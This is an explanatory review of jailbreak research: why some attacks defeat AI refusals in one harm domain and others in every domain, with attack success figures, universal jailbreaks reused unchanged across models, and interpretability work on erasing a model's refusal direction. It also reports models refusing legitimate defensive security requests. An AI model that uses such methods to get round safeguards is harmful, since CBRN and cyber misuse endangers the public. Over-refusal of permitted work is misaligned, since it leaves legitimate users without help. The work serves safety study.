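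AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into particular defences. Some defences, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one category of misuse. Subjects with few harmless uses may also be easier to defend, because companies can block more requests without turning away legitimate users. Even within one category, AISI found some harmful requests that models answered without a jailbreak.

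AISI found little relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. A more capable model may understand harm better, and this may still help it resist attacks, but a model can understand a request and still comply, as Grok 4.5 did with some of FAR.AI's technical requests.

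### Models that one jailbreak opened completely

On some models, a jailbreak's success hardly depends on the domain. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three jailbreaks, each of which took the researchers between 15 minutes and two and a half hours, succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of requests in every domain.

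One of the three was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It worked without modification, so it transferred to a new model as well as across subjects. Struppek and colleagues also report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, so the successes were not just wrong answers.

A later test by FAR.AI had almost the same outcome. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests. With one short text, reused unchanged, it complied with up to 99.4 per cent, and the attack worked in every domain tested. The model is recent, so the weakness is not confined to older systems.

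These two cases are the best evidence that refusals on very different subjects can fail together. If the models had learned to refuse each subject separately, one fixed text would be unlikely to defeat every refusal at once. The models refused nearly all direct requests, so a tester who sent only those would have concluded that the safeguards were excellent in every domain.

Despite these results, the models' refusals may be stronger in some domains than in others. An attack that succeeds almost every time can't show such differences. A weaker attack on the same models might have succeeded more often in cyber than in biology.

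### Differences within a model's own refusals

FAR.AI and AISI mostly tested complete systems, so the gaps they found between domains could come largely from filters. A study of models with public weights can help check whether refusal training is uneven too. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined how the instructions a model receives before a conversation affect its resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers kept each attack fixed and changed only a short description of the personality the model should adopt. None of the descriptions mentioned safety.

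The team tested seven models against three attacks. In 18 of the 21 combinations, at least one personality instruction made the attack more successful than it was without one. The largest change was on Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, where one attack's success rate on 50 requests rose from 2 to 58 per cent. Some personalities made attacks less successful. A different attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 54 per cent of the time by default and 2 per cent under one of the personalities. No personality consistently made models safer or less safe, and without an attack the models refused every harmful request whichever personality they were given.

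To see which subjects the attack affected, Park and colleagues returned to Llama-2-7B and used 520 requests, which a language model had sorted into categories. They looked for requests on which Llama-2-7B resisted the attack under all six conditions (the default and the five personalities). It did so for about 67 per cent of the requests for terrorist content, 60 per cent of those involving child endangerment, and 12 per cent of those involving malicious software. Park and colleagues conclude that the model resists better in categories with direct threats to human life, and suggest that safety training may protect some subjects more strongly than others.

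Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though only 12 requests were about terrorism and 10 about endangering children, compared with 162 about malicious software. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 39 to 86 per cent for terrorism and 31 to 83 per cent for child endangerment, while the upper limit for malicious software is about 18 per cent.

The reason for the gap is less certain. Requests about terrorism and children may contain more alarming words than requests for code, so the model could be reacting to the wording rather than the severity of the harm. The attack also adjusts its text for each request, so the result shows how the success of one attack method varies by subject, not how well one fixed jailbreak works across subjects. Llama-2-7B is a small, old model, and the size of the gap may be different in current ones.

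The study adds evidence that a model's own refusals can be uneven even without a commercial service's filters. It also complicates every count of the domains in which a jailbreak works. If a routine instruction can move an attack's success rate by 56 percentage points, a jailbreak that works in one domain under a tester's default settings might work in several inside a product that gives the model a different role. FAR.AI's study did not vary such instructions separately from the attacks.

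### Models released since September 2026

The models in FAR.AI's leaderboard study are already at least one generation old. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs public jailbreaking contests, has results for models from November 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The *Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, separately for chemical and biological weapons.

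| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

On all three models, attempts at biological requests succeeded slightly more often than attempts at chemical ones. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's finding that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better defended in biology, because the models, attacks and requests were all different, and the biological requests here may have been easier to get answered. But it is a reason not to assume that models generally have strong protection in biology.

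Gray Swan's figures also don't show how many jailbreaks are universal. A success rate of 2.9 per cent could mean that a few jailbreaks work on most requests or that many work on one request each. Separate rates for two subjects don't show whether the same jailbreaks succeeded on both.

Attackers who can adapt sometimes succeed even against a highly resistant model. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, participants' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent on the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4 per cent on the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

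SpaceXAI's newer models may also have improved since FAR.AI's test. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (August 2026), by the security company F5, reports that Grok 4.5 ranked last when it joined the company's index. A later model, Grok 4.7 High, ranks third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. An overall ranking cannot show whether SpaceXAI strengthened all five of FAR.AI's domains or again repaired only some of them.

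## Why do some jailbreaks stay on one subject while others spread?

Explanations of jailbreaks usually start with *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. The models it tested, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are long obsolete, but researchers still use the two categories.

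### Two failure modes

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. These objectives are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can make them conflict. For example, it might include a harmless-looking instruction that is hard to follow while refusing. The model then has to give up some safety or some obedience, and sometimes it gives up safety. To check that the conflict mattered, Wei and colleagues rewrote two such attacks on GPT-4 to remove it. On 32 harmful requests, one attack's success rate fell from 22 to 6 per cent, and the other's from 25 per cent to zero.

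Mismatched generalisation arises because a model gets its abilities from a huge and varied body of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. Some requests are therefore within its abilities but unlike anything in its safety training. GPT-4 could read requests written in a common text encoding, and in one attack it gave harmful answers to 34 per cent of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3 per cent, mainly because it couldn't understand the requests.

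The paper's main results pool all subjects, so the breadth of the jailbreaks each failure mode produces has to be inferred. Competing objectives should produce broad jailbreaks. An instruction that conflicts with refusing doesn't have to be about chemistry or malware, so it should weaken refusals on both. Mismatched generalisation could produce broad or narrow jailbreaks, depending on what the safety training missed. If it missed a form of text, such as an encoding or a rare language, an attacker can put a request on any subject into that form. The weakness is confined to one subject if that subject is what the training missed.

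A narrow jailbreak therefore suggests mismatched generalisation, but a broad one could come from either failure. The two failures are also hard to tell apart in practice. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the success of a harmful request disguised as an innocent educational question to competing objectives, because the model puts helpfulness first. Mismatched generalisation could equally explain it, if the safety training contained too few disguises of that kind. The same paper acknowledges that the reasons safeguards fail are still poorly understood.

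Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone would fix neither problem. The training method behind GPT-4's predecessors penalised a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so it had to balance safety against staying close to that behaviour. Larger models also gain abilities that safety training then has to cover. The argument has held up reasonably well, since the systems that now resist jailbreaks best have much more elaborate safeguards as well as larger models.

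Neither failure mode explains why, on a given model, one attack works in a single domain and another works in four. The difference has two main possible explanations.

### Barriers and strength

The simpler account is that each domain has a barrier of some height and each attack has a strength. A broad jailbreak is then just a strong one, or one used on a model whose barriers are all low. In its plainest form:

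log-odds of success = strength of the attack − height of the barrier

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. Zero means a 50 per cent chance of success, and about 1.1 means 75 per cent, which is FAR.AI's threshold for calling a jailbreak universal in a domain.

The formula is a simple case of item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. In an exam, the formula compares a candidate's ability with a question's difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to safety tests, with AI models as the candidates and safe responses as the correct answers. In the example here, the attack is the candidate and the domain is the question.

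Suppose a model's barriers are 1 for cyber, 2 for explosives, 3 for chemistry and 5 for biology. Three attacks have strengths of 2.2, 4.2 and 6.2. A fourth has a strength of 1, plus a bonus of 5.2 in biology because something about it suits that subject.

| Attack | Cyber | Explosives | Chemistry | Biology | Domains covered at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 77% | 55% | 31% | 6% | 1 |
| Medium | 96% | 90% | 77% | 31% | 3 |
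| Strong | 99% | 99% | 96% | 77% | 4 |
| Suited to biology | 50% | 27% | 12% | 77% | 1 |

The first three attacks differ only in strength, but a tester would call one of them narrow and another universal. The label depends just as much on the model. If all four barriers had a height of 1, even the weak attack would succeed 77 per cent of the time in every domain, and someone who had tested only that model would think the attack was a general-purpose jailbreak.

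The barrier account predicts that, on any one model, the order of difficulty across domains is the same for every attack. An attack that works in biology, the best-defended domain here, should therefore also work in the other three. The fourth attack works in biology but fails in the others, which can't happen if strength and barriers are all that matter.

### Evidence for and against common barriers

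In FAR.AI's leaderboard study, domains ranked in nearly the same order of weakness under random attacks as under expert-built ones. This shows that some domains were easier to attack on average, which seems to support the barrier account. But individual attacks could still have departed from the pattern, because each set was spread over 23 basic types. If some types worked better on biology and others on cyber, averaging would largely cancel out the differences.

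A benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, gives a less favourable result. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with public weights on 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside jailbreaks. Across the eleven categories of request, which included violent crime and defamation, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 1.56 to 20.31 per cent for plain requests, but only from 14.78 to 22.66 per cent for the same requests inside jailbreaks.

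If the attacks had added the same strength everywhere, the gaps would have remained. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent. By the formula above, the same added strength should have raised the rate for sexual content from 20.31 to about 76 per cent. Instead, it fell slightly, to 17.67 per cent. The formula is only a rough guide to averages over many models and attacks, but the discrepancy is very large.

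Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks change a request so much that models no longer recognise it. Refusals would then fall most in the categories that models normally refuse most often. On this view, a broad jailbreak avoids all the safeguards at once rather than overcoming each one, as mismatched generalisation would predict for an unfamiliar form of text.

The grading could also have produced some of this pattern. In a check against human labels, the benchmark's automated judge wrongly marked 37.9 per cent of safe answers as unsafe. Its error rate must have been lower in the main test, where it marked only 18.65 per cent of all answers under attack as unsafe. But if the odd formats of jailbroken answers led the judge to make this mistake about equally often on every subject, the categories would look more alike than they are. The plain rates are also imprecise, because each category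 had only 24 requests, each put to eight models. The figure for violent crime comes from three unsafe answers out of 192.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether some models are weak on every subject. They analysed how 81 models responded to 398 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. If each model had one general tendency to refuse, a single number per model should predict its responses well. They hid a fifth of the responses, predicted them, and scored the predictions with log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes and is lower for better predictions. The best method using one number per model scored 0.322, while a method using a separate number for each of seven harm categories scored 0.255.

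Excluding copyright, most correlations between categories were between about 0.65 and 0.85, so a model that is weak on one subject is usually weak on others too. Copyright correlated less with the other categories, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on whether the model has memorised it.

Some of the apparent differences between subjects may come from how the requests were posed. Stewart and colleagues also tried grouping the requests into direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. These three types predicted responses almost as well as the seven subjects did, with a score of 0.258 and fewer quantities to estimate. When they removed the copyright requests, separating direct requests from scenario requests still helped, but only a little (0.278 against 0.293).

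Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar mixture across eight safety benchmarks. One underlying factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between models, and three explained 77 per cent. One of the three was truthfulness, which has little to do with harm domains, so these figures are weaker evidence against a general tendency to refuse than they appear. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks made up of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. For harmful requests, a general tendency seems to explain much, but not all, of the difference between models.

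An older comparison suggests that models can differ in which domains they defend best. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from 2023 and several small DeepSeek models. The GPT models resisted better in most areas. On misinformation, for example, attacks on DeepSeek succeeded 64 per cent of the time, nearly three times the rate for GPT. The DeepSeek models did better on chemical and biological requests, where the paper reports that all of them resisted. But its case studies mention a DeepSeek model producing detailed chemical synthesis plans, so this result may partly reflect how the researchers sorted requests into categories.

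A reversal of this kind would refute the idea that models differ only in overall strength. It would be compatible with the barrier account, because each model can have its own set of barriers. To test that account, researchers need to compare attacks on the same model and check whether the easy domains differ from one attack to another.

### Attacks that suit a subject

In the second account, an attack's strength depends partly on the subject. This could happen with dual-use knowledge, for instance if an attack makes a harmful request look like legitimate professional work. What looks like routine work for a chemist would do little to make a request for malware look routine. Such an attack would be strong in its own field and weak elsewhere, like the fourth attack in the table. The formula then needs another term:

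log-odds of success = strength of the attack + fit with the subject − height of the barrier

*Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this extra term. It found that some contexts made models refuse less mainly on the matching subject, while one kind made them refuse less across all harm categories.

Some contexts work mainly on the matching subject, which fixed barriers don't easily explain. If a chemistry context only added general strength, it would weaken refusals in other fields too. General strength may still matter, though, because one kind of context had a broad effect.

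FAR.AI's study supports the same conclusion, although less clearly. Timm and colleagues measured each technique's effect as the difference in success rate between attacks that included it and attacks that didn't. They illustrate the results with six techniques on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three raised success rates in every domain on both models, and three had mixed effects. The six were chosen to show this contrast, so we can't tell from them how common each kind is.

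A technique can have uneven effects across subjects without being suited to particular ones. In the table above, replacing the weak attack with the medium one adds the same strength in every domain, yet success rises by 19 percentage points in cyber, 35 in explosives, 46 in chemistry and 25 in biology. Gains are small where an attack already succeeds most of the time, or where the barrier is too high for a moderate increase in strength to help much. A filter in front of the model can also hide a technique's effect in the domains the filter covers.

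The barrier account would be hard to defend if a technique raised success in one domain and lowered it in another, or if many individual jailbreaks worked in a hard domain but not in an easier one. Average success rates, which most studies report, can't reveal the second pattern.

FAR.AI's choice of requests probably also made subject-specific effects look smaller than they are. For the technical half of its test set, the team tried to write requests with no plausible innocent use. It asked outside experts whether each one could be reworded to sound benign without changing its substance, and revised those that could. This makes it easier to judge whether an answer is harmful, but it also removes many of the ambiguous requests for which an appearance of professional work would be most persuasive, and real attackers can still use those.

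The evidence therefore supports a combination of the two accounts. Models have a general tendency to refuse, domains differ in how well they are defended, and stronger attacks work in more domains. But some attacks also gain or lose strength depending on the subject. No study here has separated this effect from an attack's overall strength and from the effects of filters, so how much it contributes to the difference between narrow and broad jailbreaks is still unknown.

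### Why text is a poor guide to legitimacy

If some jailbreaks work by making a request look professional, training models to spot the pretence is difficult, because professionals and attackers can send identical requests for dual-use knowledge. The rest of the conversation may contain clues, but the user supplied those too. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a model can't make a truly informed decision in such cases, because anyone can invent a job, an employer or a purpose. Accepting such claims helps impostors, but ignoring them means turning away people who are telling the truth.

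Experts also have trouble judging the purpose of some requests. Two specialists rated how clearly each of FAR.AI's technical requests served a harmful purpose. They largely agreed on biology, cyber, and radiological and nuclear requests, but agreed less on chemistry and explosives. Timm and colleagues suggest that procedures and materials in those two fields overlap more with ordinary education, industry and safety work, so intent is harder to infer when it isn't stated. Attacks that imitate legitimate work might therefore succeed more often in chemistry and explosives, although the study did not test this.

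Claiming a professional role doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to comply, and may make it more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students had sent to AI models while defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. The three models, which date from 2024, refused 21.8 per cent of the requests that mentioned the user's authorisation or defensive role, and 11.6 per cent of the rest.

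Users may have been more likely to mention authorisation when they were asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. To check, Campbell and colleagues reworded the requests to remove the claims of authorisation without changing the tasks, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. The claims therefore seem to have made refusal more likely. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, because attackers often make them falsely. They detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

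The study also shows that refusal rates can vary widely within a single domain. Among defensive cybersecurity requests, the models refused 43.8 per cent of those for help with making systems more secure and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading system logs. A jailbreak that seems to work on cybersecurity as a whole may therefore work only on the parts the tester included.

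The results suggest that professional framing is not always a reliable way past a model's refusals. Claiming to be a professional could make one model more likely to help and another more likely to refuse, depending on their training examples. If a developer trains a model heavily against false claims of this kind in cybersecurity, an attack that once worked might instead make refusal more likely, but the model might also refuse more genuine defenders. The same attack might still work in chemistry if the training examples there were different.

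### A property of the attack and the model together

A jailbreak that works on many subjects with one model can fail on all of them with another. In an extreme example from the 2023 experiments, a role-play jailbreak succeeded on 75 per cent of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. On a larger set of 317 requests, which Wei and colleagues had not seen when they designed their attacks, it succeeded on 86 per cent with GPT-4 and again on none with Claude.

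For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks Wei and colleagues tried succeeded on Claude, and the same was true of GPT-4. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request when they put it inside the role-play attacks. The training seems to have taught Claude to reject the role-play format itself, which stopped those attacks on every subject but did little against other kinds.

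A jailbreak can be less effective than asking directly. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo gave harmful answers to 9.7 per cent of plain requests, but only 2.6 per cent of requests that used jailbreaks written by hand. Those jailbreaks made almost no difference to the largest DeepSeek model, which gave harmful answers to 40.0 per cent of requests without them and 41.2 per cent with them. Yet one automated attack succeeded more than half the time on both models. In the MLCommons benchmark, three of the eight models also gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet say whether those models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or gave answers that the judge misread.

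An attack's strength therefore varies from model to model. It depends on which instructions the model follows most readily, which forms of text it can understand, and which attacks its developer has already trained it to reject. How well an attack suits a subject also depends on the model, because models learn from different examples of harmful and legitimate work. The barriers can also change between versions of a model, as they apparently did for biology between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5.

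Retargetability therefore depends on both the attack and the model, along with any filters around the model. A jailbreak that works in four domains on one version of a system may not work as broadly on another model, or on the same model after an update, so each needs its own test.

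## Is there one refusal mechanism inside the model, or many?

Testing a model's answers can show which subjects a jailbreak works on, but not why the refusals on those subjects fail together. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its learned numbers), researchers can run the model and measure what happens inside it when it refuses. Most of this work suggests that refusals on different harmful subjects share much of their mechanism, though the mechanism is more complicated than it first appeared.

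### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Each layer of the model in turn updates these numbers, using information from earlier tokens. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, each list has 5,120 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a pattern of change in which some numbers rise and others fall in fixed proportions. Many researchers think models represent concepts such as truth or sentiment as directions.

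Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared its average activations:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and averaged (4, 1, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 1, 3) on harmless ones. The direction would be the difference, (3, 0, −1). To score a new request, we multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add the results. A request with activations of (5, 2, 1) scores 14, and one with (1, 2, 4) scores −1, so the first looks much more like the harmful examples.

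The team calculated many such directions for each model, from different layers and token positions, and kept the one that had the most effect on refusal and the least on other behaviour. The 13 open models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

The models normally refused almost all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers erased the direction from a model's activations, it refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. When they added the direction during harmless requests, the model refused those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

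Erasing the direction had little effect on other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on three general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because the test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

These experiments show that the direction helps to cause refusal, but not that it is the only cause. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9 per cent of 159 requests. When the model also received its default instructions, which contain safety guidelines, it gave harmful answers to only 4.4 per cent. The instructions seem to have kept it refusing through some other mechanism.

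The method is also better at finding what refusals have in common than how they differ. The harmful examples covered many subjects, so a feature that appeared only in chemistry requests would contribute little to the average.

### Why a shared direction would make failures broad

If refusals about explosives, pathogens and malware all depend on one signal, a prompt that suppresses the signal will weaken all of them, even if it mentions none of those subjects. Arditi and colleagues observed this suppression in a small model, Qwen 1.8B. To each of 128 harmful requests they added an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an algorithm had optimised to prevent refusal. The refusal direction fell to about the level seen on harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the network that contribute most to the direction normally draw on the request, but with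 the suffix present they drew mainly on the suffix. The team analysed only one suffix on one model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

A shared signal would help explain how one fixed text could defeat the refusals of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1 Pro in every domain that FAR.AI tested. Some domains could still be harder to attack than others because they activate the signal more strongly, which may account for the barriers of different heights in the previous section. A single mechanism is therefore compatible with narrow jailbreaks, as long as they fail in other domains because they are too weak to overcome the signal there.

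### More than one direction

Later work found that many directions can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effect on the model's answers rather than by comparing averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found "concept cones" of up to five dimensions. A cone contains every direction that can be made by mixing a few basic directions in positive amounts, and directions throughout these cones affected refusal. Directions from the higher-dimensional cones worked less reliably, especially in smaller models.

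A model can have several refusal directions without having several refusal mechanisms. Two directions at right angles look unrelated but can still interact as the model processes text. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two such directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that passed this test and affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once prevented more refusals, which suggests that they affect refusal in partly different ways.

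However, these separate mechanisms may not correspond to separate subjects. The team optimised all the directions towards the same set of target answers, using a mixture of harmful requests, so the method was not designed to find separate directions for weapons and fraud. Each mechanism might contribute to refusals on every subject. A jailbreak that disabled only some of them would then be weak on all subjects, rather than strong on one and useless on the rest.

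*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compares them. Some kinds concern safety or content rules, such as those on hate speech and help with crime, while others concern requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to 0. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

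Despite these differences, strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, with some leading the model to cite a policy and others leading it to ask for missing information. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Many kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and each also had some of its own.

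Removing a direction is a better test of whether refusals share a mechanism than adding one, because a strong enough push along almost any refusal-related direction might make a model refuse. When the team removed the safety direction, refusals collapsed on most of the safety categories, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Safety refusals therefore seem to depend on a common mechanism that other refusals use only in part. However, the categories were much broader than chemistry or cyber, and the team estimated each direction from only 32 requests of each type.

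*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found more separation in the same Gemma model. For each of two categories of refusal, removing the features aligned with that category's direction selectively reduced refusals in that category. The two directions had their effects in different layers. Specialised features can therefore influence whether a model refuses, as well as how it words the refusal. The paper tested only two categories in one model, so it is hard to know how common this is.

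Several smaller influences could also act on one dominant mechanism. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) found this in a Llama 3 8B model trained to refuse jailbreaks. One direction governed most of the refusal behaviour, while smaller ones, representing features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, strengthened or weakened it. Those features concern the form of a prompt, so they could affect refusals on any subject.

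### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests these possibilities in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

The researchers measured activations at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that a chat system adds. The models' mistakes were the most useful cases, because in them the models accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations similar to those of other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, their activations looked more like those of harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern.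 The activations thus seemed to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and the model's coming response at the end of the prompt.

The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also quite different, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. To test what each one did, Zhao and colleagues asked the models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Strengthening the harmfulness direction on a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction left it at "No". The researchers concluded that the refusal direction triggers refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

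The evidence about the harmfulness direction is stronger than the evidence about the refusal direction. Refusals often begin with "No", so the refusal direction could make that word more likely whatever the model's judgement of the request. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, the refusal direction changes the model's answer about making a bomb from "Certainly" to "No", which, read literally, would mean the model had stopped considering the request harmful. When a reader asked about the test, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction might produce the words of a refusal without a real decision to decline. The two directions still have different effects, but the test doesn't prove that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged.

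Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks also separated the two signals, suppressing the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. In Qwen2, a detector built on the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75 per cent of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The model therefore held information about harm that did not lead it to refuse. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

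In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced a similar gap to different stages of training in OLMo-3-7B, whose developer published versions from throughout its training. The model's representation of moral content formed while it was learning to predict text and changed only modestly afterwards. The refusal direction appeared mostly in later training. The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its closest precursor was 0.155, about twice the chance level in a matched test. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals on the test requests from 25 per cent to zero but barely affected the model's moral judgements.

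Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests to find out what refusal depended on. In OLMo, refusal responded mainly to a single harm signal, not to the wider moral information the model used to judge right and wrong. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal did depend on broader moral content. How closely refusal follows a model's understanding may therefore vary between models.

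### The two-stage hypothesis

These findings suggest a possible reason why some jailbreaks are narrow and others broad. A model might first detect harm, using features that partly depend on the subject, and then refuse through a mechanism that is largely shared across subjects. A narrow jailbreak would disrupt detection on one subject, while a broad one, such as an instruction that creates competing objectives, would disrupt the shared mechanism, so the model would detect the harm but comply anyway.

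Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this division, as harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. They suggest this could explain why training a model to accept unsafe content in one area can make it unsafe in others, since the training may change the shared refusal mechanism without changing how the model recognizes harm in each category.

The hypothesis also gives a possible meaning to the terms in the earlier formula for an attack's success. The attack's fit with a subject would reflect how much it disrupts recognition on that subject, and its general strength would reflect how much it disrupts refusal.

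Breadth alone would not reveal which stage had failed, because some disguises, such as encodings, can hide any subject. There are therefore at least three patterns to look for inside the model:

| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Disguises one subject | Weak on that subject only | Weak on that subject only |
| Disguises any subject | Weak on all subjects | Weak on all subjects |
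| Disrupts the shared refusal mechanism | Strong on all subjects | Weak on all subjects |

Jailbreaks can affect either signal. According to *HARC* (2026), a paper on training models to link the two more closely, attacks suppress the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model begins its answer.

The hypothesis would be wrong about narrow jailbreaks if most of them left the harm signal for their subject intact. It would be wrong about the shared mechanism if researchers could stop refusals on one subject without affecting the model's recognition of harm on that subject or its refusals on others. The selective effects in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* may be a step towards such a result. And if a harmfulness direction estimated from one subject worked equally well on every other, recognition of harm would not be subject-specific.

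This last possibility is difficult to test because requests on the same subject share many words. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, a forum post about an earlier OLMo model, measured how well directions for different categories separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the requests to remove shared words lowered some scores from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in early versions of the model. For violence and privacy, the scores were almost perfect even before training, so those directions must have reflected incidental differences in the text. Wording could also explain part of the differences Zhao and colleagues found between categories.

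A more direct test would apply narrow and broad jailbreaks to one model and measure both signals on each subject. None of the studies described here did this, so the hypothesis is plausible but rests on combining separate findings.

### Effects that spread from one category to others

If refusals share a mechanism, changing it with examples from one category should also affect refusals in other categories. Two studies from 2026 tested this, one by making models safer and the other by making them less safe.

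*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that accept images as well as text. Adding an image to a harmful written request often makes such models comply. The researchers averaged a model's activations over harmful requests it refused and over harmful requests it answered, then took the direction from the first average to the second. Arditi and colleagues' direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas this one separates two outcomes for harmful requests, so it should be more informative about the second stage.

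The team's defence removes the part of an image's effect that lies along this direction. To see whether the defence worked across subjects, they used LLaVA-1.5-7B to estimate a direction from each of five categories and tested it on the other four. The table gives attack success rates.

| Category attacked | No defence | Directions from the other four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to animals | 76.7% | 3.8–6.4% |
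| Financial harm | 90.7% | 19.8–25.4% |
| Privacy violations | 85.3% | 10.9–13.8% |
| Self-harm | 80.0% | 7.6–10.6% |
| Violence | 92.0% | 13.0–15.2% |

The category under attack mattered more than the category the direction came from, which made little difference. Financial requests remained the hardest to defend. We would expect this if the categories shared a mechanism but differed in how strongly they activated it. Removing a random direction instead had almost no effect.

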